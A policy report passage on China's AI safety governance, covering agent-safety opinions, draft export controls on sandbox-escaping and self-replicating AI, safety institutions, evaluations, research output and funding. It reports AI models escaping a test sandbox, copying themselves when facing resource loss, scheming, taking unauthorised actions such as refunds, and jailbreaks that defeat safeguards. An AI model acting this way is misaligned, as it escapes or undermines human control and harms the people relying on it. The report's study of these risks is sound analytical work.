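The government document closest to version 3.0's concerns is the May 2026 set of opinions on AI agents. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, the document lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the opinions, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. They should also tell users which decisions an agent makes by itself and leave the final decision to the user.

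No regulator can fine a developer for breaching an opinion, so foreign reports have overstated the force of these duties by calling them "rules" that "require" things of developers. The duties are also so general that a company could claim to have complied after only slightly improving its ability to block a runaway agent.

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety that sorts 11 threats by what an agent does: perceive, plan, remember and act. Most are everyday operational problems, such as leaked data, tools used without permission, and one failure setting off another. The report also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China took as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. TC260 proposed eight new standards and wants to write six of them within two years.

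Officials have also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. China's Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard.

The regulator seems to have the right dangers in mind. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that get around a sandbox (the sealed environment in which developers test a model), cross safety boundaries and attack real systems outside. A standard covering all three would go much further than anything now in force, but one limited to agents' identities and passwords would be easier to write and would probably meet less resistance.

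### An AI law without a date

Groups of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University have each proposed a general AI law. None of the three drafts is a government bill. The first two are about 30 pages each. The Nanjing group, led by Chen Kun, published its draft on April 9, 2026. It is only 13 pages because the group wants a short "basic law" of principles, with separate laws on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI.

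Article 25 of the Nanjing draft bans AI uses that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate minors, or involve unlawful surveillance or discrimination on a large scale. Article 26 lists high-risk activities, most of them defined by where people use the AI, such as courts, hospitals, banks and critical infrastructure. One category covers systems whose abilities could cause systemic risk. The abilities it lists include "social mobilization", "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and similar content) and "automated decision-making", which might cover an out-of-control agent. It doesn't list designing pathogens or escaping from tests. Judging by AI Safety in China's description, these two articles would be a weak basis for regulating the most dangerous models.

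The scholars' drafts may have little effect for now. In the same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions for a unified AI law were "not ripe" and that passing one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The research into broader legislation that a Foreign Ministry official mentioned at the UN in August could go on for years.

Economic conditions help to explain the hesitation. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, point out that DeepSeek's success made China's leaders confident about technology while the economy was still weak. Leaders who usually alternate between control and growth therefore had reasons to pursue both at once, for the first time since they began to pay close attention to AI in 2017. A voluntary framework whose language gets stricter every year suits leaders with both aims.

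### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, a month after TC260 listed foreign export controls as a risk, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban companies from exporting some of these technologies and require a licence to export the others. The ministries took comments until November 15. Companies have had to register exports of these technologies since the day the draft appeared.

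The most important item for catastrophic risk is on the export draft's prohibited list. It covers AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself, according to a summary by Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Escape and self-replication were already listed as concerns in the Framework, and under the export draft they also help determine whether a company may send its technology abroad.

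The commerce ministry's spokesman explained the item by saying that such technologies could threaten China and "the shared security of humanity" if they fell into the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. He also said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. But a Chinese company could still build such a system and use it in China, where it might escape just as easily.

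A larger group of models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any of which would trigger the requirement: training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least two trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten on one of many measures. No Chinese model released by October 20 was estimated to have reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that many operations. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third could cover models that are popular but not especially capable, since it counts how often people use them.

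These licences should not stop companies from releasing open-weight models. Anything already public is exempt, and the ministry has promised "automatic licensing" for open-source releases, which it said means that a company can export as soon as it has reported. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the government mainly wants to monitor releases rather than obstruct them, but it would gain a way to delay or block one later.

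The prohibited list could be a bigger obstacle, because the automatic licences cover restricted technology, not prohibited technology. The best general-purpose models are also getting good at hacking, so if officials define malicious code broadly, companies could lose the right to publish their strongest models. If officials define it narrowly, the ban might cover only specialised cyber weapons, which few companies would want to publish anyway.

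The draft has other weaknesses as protection against misuse. Because public models are exempt, a developer who has nearly finished a powerful model has a reason to publish it before the list becomes final. Foreign customers could also use any of these models through an app or online service without a licence. That is partly defensible, since a company can cut off a hacker who uses its online service, but only if it monitors how the service is used. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, though The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a company using its own overseas data centre could qualify for an automatic licence.

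The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that control and leverage explain the draft better than safety does. The draft covers chip designs, large computing clusters and software for combining different makers' chips, none of which directly helps anyone build a weapon. It also covers deals that put a Chinese company under foreign control, even if no code crosses the border. This looks like a response to Manus, an agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before Beijing had the deal reversed. The ministries also want to ban exports of especially accurate deepfake detection tools, which other countries could use to protect themselves.

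That argument is convincing for most of the 23 items, but it doesn't explain the one on malicious code, sandbox escape and self-replication, where the ministry's stated reason fits what it wants to ban. The safety provisions may well be both sincere and a small part of a trade policy.

### One escape, followed through the rules

The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from a Beijing company, got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Chinese officials say they fear this kind of behaviour.

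Version 3.0 of the Framework, published a month later, describes the problem well and warns of models that exploit flaws in a test environment to escape it, but Moonshot did not have to follow its advice. TC260 had also issued guidelines in September 2025 on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but those are voluntary and do not explicitly address frontier risks. The May opinions on agents ask developers to detect and block improper behaviour, but also set no penalty for failing to do so.

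Under the generative AI measures, regulators can warn a company, order it to correct a problem and, in serious cases, suspend its service. Other laws allow fines. The measures apply to Moonshot because it runs a public chatbot in China. Regulators could punish the company for launching without the required filing or for letting its chatbot produce banned content. The filing tests do not cover whether the model can leave a sandbox. The ethics rules require a company to have its project reviewed, but do not require the reviewers to reject a model that escapes.

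The draft export controls would not help either, because they exempt public technology and Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights. The model has more than two trillion parameters, and without the exemption its escape might even have raised the question of whether it belonged on the prohibited list.

The answer would change if the model had done serious damage to a real network. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that under China's 2025 incident reporting rules, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. A company that hid one could be punished. Prosecutors could also consider the ordinary law against breaking into computer systems, but it was written for people who intend to break in, and it is unclear how a court would treat a company whose model did so on its own.

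Officials have warned about loss of control and, in the opinions on agents, told developers to deal with it. But a company can be punished only for neglecting a filing or a review, or for concealing the damage afterwards. The planned mandatory standard is the most likely way to change this. Its drafters would have to include a test for escape or for resisting shutdown, and the CAC would need people who can run it.

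## Which Chinese institutions work on AI safety, and whom do they answer to?

Researchers at a state laboratory in Shanghai, a think tank under the industry ministry and a handful of institutes in Beijing could test a model for escape or resistance to shutdown. None of these institutions appears to have the power to demand a model from a company before release. CnAISDA, the network that represents several of them abroad, does not test models itself.

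### How CnAISDA came about

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models for severe risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which China also attended. Singer and colleagues found that the announcements made a group of well-connected Chinese scholars want an institute of their own. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea. A month later, the Party's plenum called for an AI safety oversight system. In the following months, several groups seemed to be bidding to become China's institute.

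Some of them set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which he leads, opened the same month.

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. A few Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no such institute.

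CnAISDA's website was online by February 6, 2025, and the association debuted on February 11 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, which helped organise the event, published an account of it the next day, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). In July 2026 the institute confirmed that the official launch was in February 2025. The launch is sometimes dated to June 2025, probably because Singer and colleagues' study came out that month, but that study also gives February.

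### Members, leaders and resources

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which both belong to MIIT

CCID is the surprising one because it mostly supports industry, including the semiconductor association, and had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative services, or may be there to advocate for development among so many safety specialists.

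When the website appeared, it named ten experts but no director. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the team behind the Singer study, lists Yao, Xue, Zhou Bowen and Zeng among the leaders, along with Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. Fu Ying has been the main spokesperson, although the website did not mention her. The address and telephone number are Tsinghua's.

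It is unclear whom CnAISDA answers to. Its founders say they have the government's support, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed this. Singer and colleagues think the NDRC may have been the sponsor but could not confirm it. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office.

The British institute, by contrast, is part of the government and started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The American one is also a government body, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both test models from companies in their own countries, for example to see whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. As of October 2025, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

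### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's founders brought a six-point document to Paris. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The difference may be a translator's choice, but a regulator can hold a developer to a threshold much more easily than to a general duty to warn.

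The passage on dangerous models is also hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. In an article that week, she argued that although such models may be easier to misuse, their openness helps people find problems.

Since then, CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted a World AI Conference session with four Turing Award winners, where CAICT led the release of updated voluntary commitments for Chinese companies, according to the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss. A year later it held a closed-door workshop on evaluation and standards for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) reports that Yao described three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion".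 He also presented new safety tests, but these came from his team at Tsinghua. CnAISDA's members publish evaluations under their own names, so it is hard to identify anything CnAISDA itself has tested.

### Why China built a network

Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai, and no candidate became the national institute. DigiChina noted that CnAISDA's list of members includes neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor a similarly named group in Shanghai. Zeng is still among the experts because he also works at the Institute of Automation.

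It also avoided a decision about which ministry was in charge. Two of the eight founders belong to MIIT and none to the CAC, although the CAC is the lead regulator of AI services. Both agencies also want to set technical standards for AI. MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety. A month later TC260, the CAC's committee, published a plan for 24 current and future safety standards. Concordia AI found plans related to severe risks in both committees' drafts.

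The other reason was that China needed a body to talk to foreigners about AI safety. China usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, but the safety institutes had started to work together outside it. Xue told the audience in Paris that CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with its foreign counterparts. A network of existing organisations could fill that role quickly, and Canada, France and India had already divided the job among several institutions.

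Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 World AI Conference, thinks foreigners are asking the wrong question when they ask where China's safety institute is. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he notes that Beijing also manages semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. In his view, Shanghai builds the tests and Beijing decides which risks to test for. This usefully describes who is good at what, though CAICT also runs a large testing programme. It doesn't establish who could stop a dangerous release.

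### The Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. It trains its own large models, called InternLM, and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. It also has the most developed account of what should happen when a model does badly.

That account began with Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) made the principle more practical by adding a yellow line, an early-warning threshold like the one the Venice signatories had proposed.

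The lab and Concordia AI turned this into a full framework in July 2025. Evaluators consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. They then define a red line, an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, a concrete scenario that could lead there. A model in the green zone is fit for routine release with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the framework calls for the developer to suspend development or deployment until the risk falls.

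Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None crossed a red line, but the results varied by risk:

| Risk | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| AI research beyond human control | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
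| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, because the risk depends on more than one model's ability |

The lab ran some of these tests on Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. It also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The green rating for cyberattacks became less reassuring a year later, after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

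In February 2026 the lab tested 13 newer models and updated five of the seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents that learn from experience. The lab gave agents memories of actions that had earned good feedback, then set them new tasks in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Many agents had learned bad habits, such as offering customers unauthorised refunds. In customer service, the share of unsafe responses rose from zero to 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and several others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero in all four fields.

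Those percentages rest on only 40 cases, apparently ten per field, and another AI model judged the answers. In a second, much larger experiment, agents looked for useful software online in 371 cases where someone had planted malicious code. They used it 82 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. A safety reminder cut Claude's rate from 86 to 3 percent, but lowered the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 only from 88 to 87 percent.

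The experiments matter for loss of control, even though an unauthorised refund is far less serious than a catastrophe, because these agents became less safe as they gained experience. A test before release would have missed that change. Evaluators everywhere have trouble with such problems, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the science of measuring AI risks as immature both in China and abroad.

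The lab also has a conflict of interest. Triolo points out that it develops frontier models, receives government support, has commercial operations and might evaluate its competitors. Its own InternLM models are on neither list of tested models. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The lab can recommend that a company suspend a model in the red zone, but the company could apparently ignore the recommendation.

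### CAICT's tests and certificates

CAICT has much closer ties to a ministry. It tests models together with the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body whose secretary-general is CAICT's president. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that MIIT officials attended the alliance's meeting in February 2026.

CAICT's safety tests, launched in April 2024, included categories for a model's desire for power and its hostility to humanity. An update in May 2025 covered only hallucinations. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, concluded in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the tests had become narrower. He withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after finding that CAICT had also tested models that write code.

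CAICT tested 15 such models in 2025, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.

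These figures are useful because all 15 models are open-weight, so a criminal could download them. CAICT published the full results in a 58-page report in November 2025. But the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, even though CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT also checks for political problems. With Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive" categories, and called this a new type of content security risk.

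In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, with certificates to follow. The tests range from the safety of coding models to AI smartphones. Registration was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay away. CAICT also anonymises most of the results it publishes, so a bank choosing a coding model would struggle to find out which two were high risk.

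Certificates may still influence companies that want to please MIIT, but they are a weak substitute for a legal requirement. Ding's newsletter also quotes an interview about frontier AI regulation with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. According to the interview, China does not require companies to do regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

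### The smaller bodies

The Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, contributes to safety more by bringing Chinese and foreign researchers together than by testing. It has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming. In March 2025 the American government put it on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Researchers may still talk to the academy, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage some people from doing so.

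Zeng's institute acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. In February 2026 it released a set of tests for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. Eighteen of the paper's 21 authors also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences where Zeng works, so the institute seems to be partly a new name for an existing team.

Zeng and his colleagues also led the writing of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and others contributed. The report assesses how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks, and finds that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The CAC organises the conference, but the report states that its conclusions do not represent any institution's or country's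 position.

TC260's safety working group writes standards but does not test models. Its January 2025 plan included a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. The group influences companies mainly through the self-assessments they complete before registering a service.

Concordia AI, which runs its own monitor of model risks, is the only organisation here that does not belong to the state. It probably has a part in the Shanghai framework and in TC260's working group because it is on good terms with the state bodies, and that may limit how harshly it can criticise them.

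Published accounts usually identify who backs these organisations but seldom give their budgets.

| Body | Backing | Answers to | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Its member institutions | Unclear, possibly the NDRC | None |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government support, plus commercial work | The state, but the exact line is unclear | None known |
| CAICT | State | MIIT | Voluntary tests and certificates |
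| Beijing Academy of AI | State | The state, but the exact line is unclear | None known |
| Zeng's Beijing institute | Unclear | Acts for the city of Beijing | None known |
| TC260 working group | State | CAC | Indirect, through registration |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | No ministry | None |

### Is it a diplomatic front?

Critics suspect that CnAISDA exists to make China look responsible abroad, and a good deal of evidence supports them. A former diplomat speaks for it, its website was only in English, and it doesn't test models. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic, think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

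Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the same 2026 conference as Triolo, is skeptical of Chinese regulators and companies as well as CnAISDA. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Company laboratories treated it as compliance. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in China, and thinks those about criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks have a better chance. Triolo was much more impressed, but he was writing mainly about the safety institutes, while Graylin was describing companies and regulators. Graylin also says that loss of control is getting more attention in some of the institutes.

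The founders' concern also looks genuine. Yao told a Shanghai audience in July 2024, seven months before the launch in Paris, that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Singer and colleagues trace such worries among Chinese scientists back to the late 2010s, before there were any foreign safety institutes they might have wanted to impress.

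The technical work is even harder to explain as diplomacy. CAICT told Chinese readers that amateurs could get attack code from leading Chinese models. The Shanghai AI Lab published tables that named the models and showed an American one behaving better than its Chinese rivals. A government that only wanted a good image abroad would have had little reason to encourage either. However, AI Frontiers considers China's safety work far less mature than America's.

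So the charge is mostly fair to CnAISDA but mostly unfair to its members. A network whose main job is to talk to foreigners can still be useful, especially if the scientists who attend its meetings also run the tests. Nobody knows whether a Chinese company would hold back a profitable model because one of these institutions advised it to. The Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests could not show whether one would, because no model reached the red zone.

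## How much research and money has followed?

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes these figures from Concordia AI's July 2026 report. The increase suggests that concern about AI has led to research, at least in universities and state laboratories. There is much less evidence on funding, because China's figures for donations don't separate AI safety from other subjects.

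### Counting the papers

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Concordia AI's database, which starts in April 2023, averaged 6 papers a month in its first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The April 2026 figure is almost four times the later average. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, Thorbecke writes that monthly output has grown roughly 60 percent since June 2025, which matches the two counts.

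For the 2024 report, Concordia AI chose papers on large models or AI for scientific research to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It included preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. It left out work on military weapons and most work on AI "security", such as protecting a model's weights from thieves. It also left out safety research on smaller models. This excludes much of the research on what happens inside a model, known as interpretability, because researchers in that field often use small models.

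The count therefore misses some relevant work, but it can also overstate progress. Comparing two single months is an unreliable way to measure a trend, since researchers tend to rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. A quick test of a new way around a chatbot's safeguards counts as much as a year-long project. Chinese researchers are also writing more about large models in general, so safety's share of the total may not have risen.

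"Chinese" is also a loose label. The 11 leading groups in the 2024 report included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

Concordia AI's count covers only China, so it shows that Chinese output is growing but not whether it is large by international standards. A fair comparison would require applying the same filter to papers from the United States and Britain, and deciding how to count the many papers with authors in several countries.

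### What the researchers study

In 2024 the most popular subject was alignment, which Concordia AI defines as controlling the tendencies of AI systems and making their actions benefit society. Interpretability was much less popular. Some groups had begun to test for severe risks. The Shanghai AI Lab wrote more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and a team at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness.

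The papers that AI Safety in China selected from June to September 2025 are more specific about how a catastrophe might happen. One of them, SafeProtein, tests AI models that design proteins. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton collected 429 toxins and viral proteins confirmed in laboratory experiments, then tried to make the models reproduce them. Some methods got past the safeguards up to 70 percent of the time.

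The Shanghai AI Lab studied whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario, an agent ran a system whose traffic suddenly surged. In another, the agent was about to lose some of the computing resources it ran on. More than half of the 21 models tested tended towards uncontrolled self-replication. The same lab's framework tests that July had put most models in the green zone for self-replication, so the result seems to depend heavily on the situation testers place the model in.

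Two other papers propose ways to stop attackers from retraining open-weight models for harm. Researchers at South China University of Technology taught a model to answer dangerous requests with something harmless and irrelevant, so it might explain how to make coffee when asked how to make a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to be dangerous, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes useless to the attacker. A team from Peking University and Tsinghua tried to erase harmful knowledge from a model so thoroughly that retraining could not bring it back, whereas most earlier methods only suppress it. Chinese companies need such defences more than most because they publish so many of their best models, but the defences only work if developers build them into those models.

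It is hard to say how much of this research concerns catastrophe and how much concerns content control. The same technique can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas and from discussing a banned political subject, and a paper about it may not mention either use. One of the Shanghai AI Lab's tests in the 2024 database checked models both for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia AI's filter should exclude papers purely about censorship. The balance was clearer outside the universities, at least in 2024, when several influential industry associations had set up AI safety and security projects that focused mainly on content and data.

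More papers have not made models safer in every respect. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving, but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. This may be partly because misuse is easier to address. A developer can train a model to refuse a list of dangerous questions, but researchers don't yet agree on how to tell whether a model would deceive the people testing it.

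### Who does the work

The July 2026 report identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. In 2024 Concordia AI counted a group as "key" if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers, positions that usually go to the senior researchers who guide a project. If Concordia AI kept that rule, some of the growth from 11 groups to 28 was almost automatic, because more groups reach three papers when everyone publishes more.

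The Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. It has a programme dedicated to safe and trustworthy AI, and its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the TC260 working group that writes AI safety standards. No state institution works primarily on safety, but Nick Corvino, in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026), considers the lab the closest to an exception. The Beijing Academy of AI trains models to make them more capable, and CAICT is a very large think tank that covers many other subjects. At both, safety competes with other work for money and staff.

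When Corvino lived in Beijing, he met talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but, he writes, had no obvious way to do so outside an underfunded PhD or a handful of jobs. Young researchers in the West can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading company thinks important. Corvino says some AI safety ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction in 2019, and researchers could pursue them because they didn't need official approval. In China's state institutions, he argues, a junior researcher with a strange idea first needs approval from more senior people.

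That is a weakness, but it matters less for work everyone already agrees is useful, such as testing models for hacking ability. The state institutions can also turn a result into a standard more easily than a small nonprofit can.

### Public money

Most of the key groups are at universities, so public grants probably pay for a good part of their research. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, will support nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). It has also sharply increased the number of projects it gives young scientists. A few dozen grants for AI safety would make a big difference to a field with 28 leading groups, but they would be too few to notice in the foundation's total.

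A national figure for safety research would also have to include science ministry grants, the budgets of laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and what companies spend on their own safety teams. (CnAISDA has no budget of its own.) Even that total could mislead. The compulsory tests before launch mostly check for banned content, so a company could truthfully report a large safety budget and have spent nearly all of it on political filters.

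Firms that sell safety testing have the same problem. EconoTimes notes that they depend on paying customers, who are most likely to pay for tests the regulator expects.

### Why donors give so little

Private donors have funded much of the independent AI safety work in the West. Corvino estimates that they give between $250 million and $600 million a year, and expects the figure to pass $1 billion in 2027, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public and some of their shareholders become much richer. He says independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". EconoTimes points out that the available figures don't show how much independent groups there receive, so his claim is an informed impression.

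China has plenty of rich people who could change that. Corvino's figures show how little of China's private wealth goes to charity of any kind:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Their combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Charitable donations, 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |

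American billionaires are about four times as rich as Chinese ones, but Americans give 27 times as much to charity. Donations from individuals are nearly 80 times as large in the US as in China. This matters because AI safety has been an unusual cause, and a rich individual can support one more easily than a company that has to stay on good terms with officials.

Western giving to AI safety equals between 0.04 and 0.11 percent of all American charitable donations. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their smaller total, AI safety would get about $9 million to $23 million a year. This estimate is rough because it mixes years and counts some European donors, but it suggests that Chinese donors could care as much about AI risk as Western donors and still give less than half of the £50 million a year that Britain's safety institute started with.

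The law also steers donors towards familiar causes. Since 2016 the Charity Law has required charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. In 2023 legislators added a clause stating that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. Health received 37 percent of donations that year and education 25 percent. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or about 10 percent, but the category covers every science. Corvino also heard from people who were reluctant to donate because of past corruption scandals.

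Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law of 2016, which the public security authorities help enforce, a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. The researcher Shawn Shieh found that many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but got that share from domestic sources within a few years of the law. Corvino thinks Beijing would probably not allow large foreign donations for AI safety even if it fully accepted the case for the work.

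Corvino concludes that the main obstacle to AI safety in China is a lack of resources rather than ideology. He is persuasive about independent groups, though their shortage of money is partly political, because the Party chose to supervise civil society and limit foreign funding. His argument explains less about the state, which already funds tens of thousands of research projects a year and could fund a few hundred more on loss of control without private donors.

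### How close is China to a third?

Concordia AI's 2024 report lists minimum funding levels for safety among the topics Chinese experts had recently begun to discuss. Under the proposals in the Oxford and Beijing statements, a third of AI research budgets would go to safety. To check whether a laboratory meets that level, an auditor would need to know its total spending on AI research and how much of it went to safety. Papers are a crude substitute for these figures, but they give some idea of how far spending is from a third.

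If the Shanghai AI Lab co-authored a tenth of the 57 papers in April 2026, that is about six papers. Those six would make up a third of its research only if the lab published about 18 papers on all subjects that month, which seems low for an institution that trains its own family of large models. The lab also shared credit for at least some of the six with other institutions.

The 57 papers were almost certainly far less than a third of what Chinese researchers published on large models and AI for science that month. For 57 to be a third, the national total would have to be only 171.

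The shortfall in money is probably larger than the shortfall in papers. A safety team can test an existing model fairly cheaply, but training a new one may take thousands of chips for weeks. A lab could therefore devote a third of its papers but only a small part of its budget to safety.

The answer would also depend on what the auditor counted. Alignment research makes a chatbot more obedient, which customers like, so a company could relabel some of its ordinary product work as safety. A Chinese company could also count its content filters. If the auditor counted only work on risks from weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control, a third would be very hard to reach, and the paper counts don't suggest that China is near it.

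## What do Chinese AI companies do about severe risks?

In May 2024 Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, to publish a plan for staying below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Chinese law does not require developers to stop in such cases. But the commitments are voluntary, and no inspector checks whether companies keep them.

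Two years later, in June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The company published scores for programming but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Without such results, nobody outside Zhipu could tell whether the model posed an intolerable risk.

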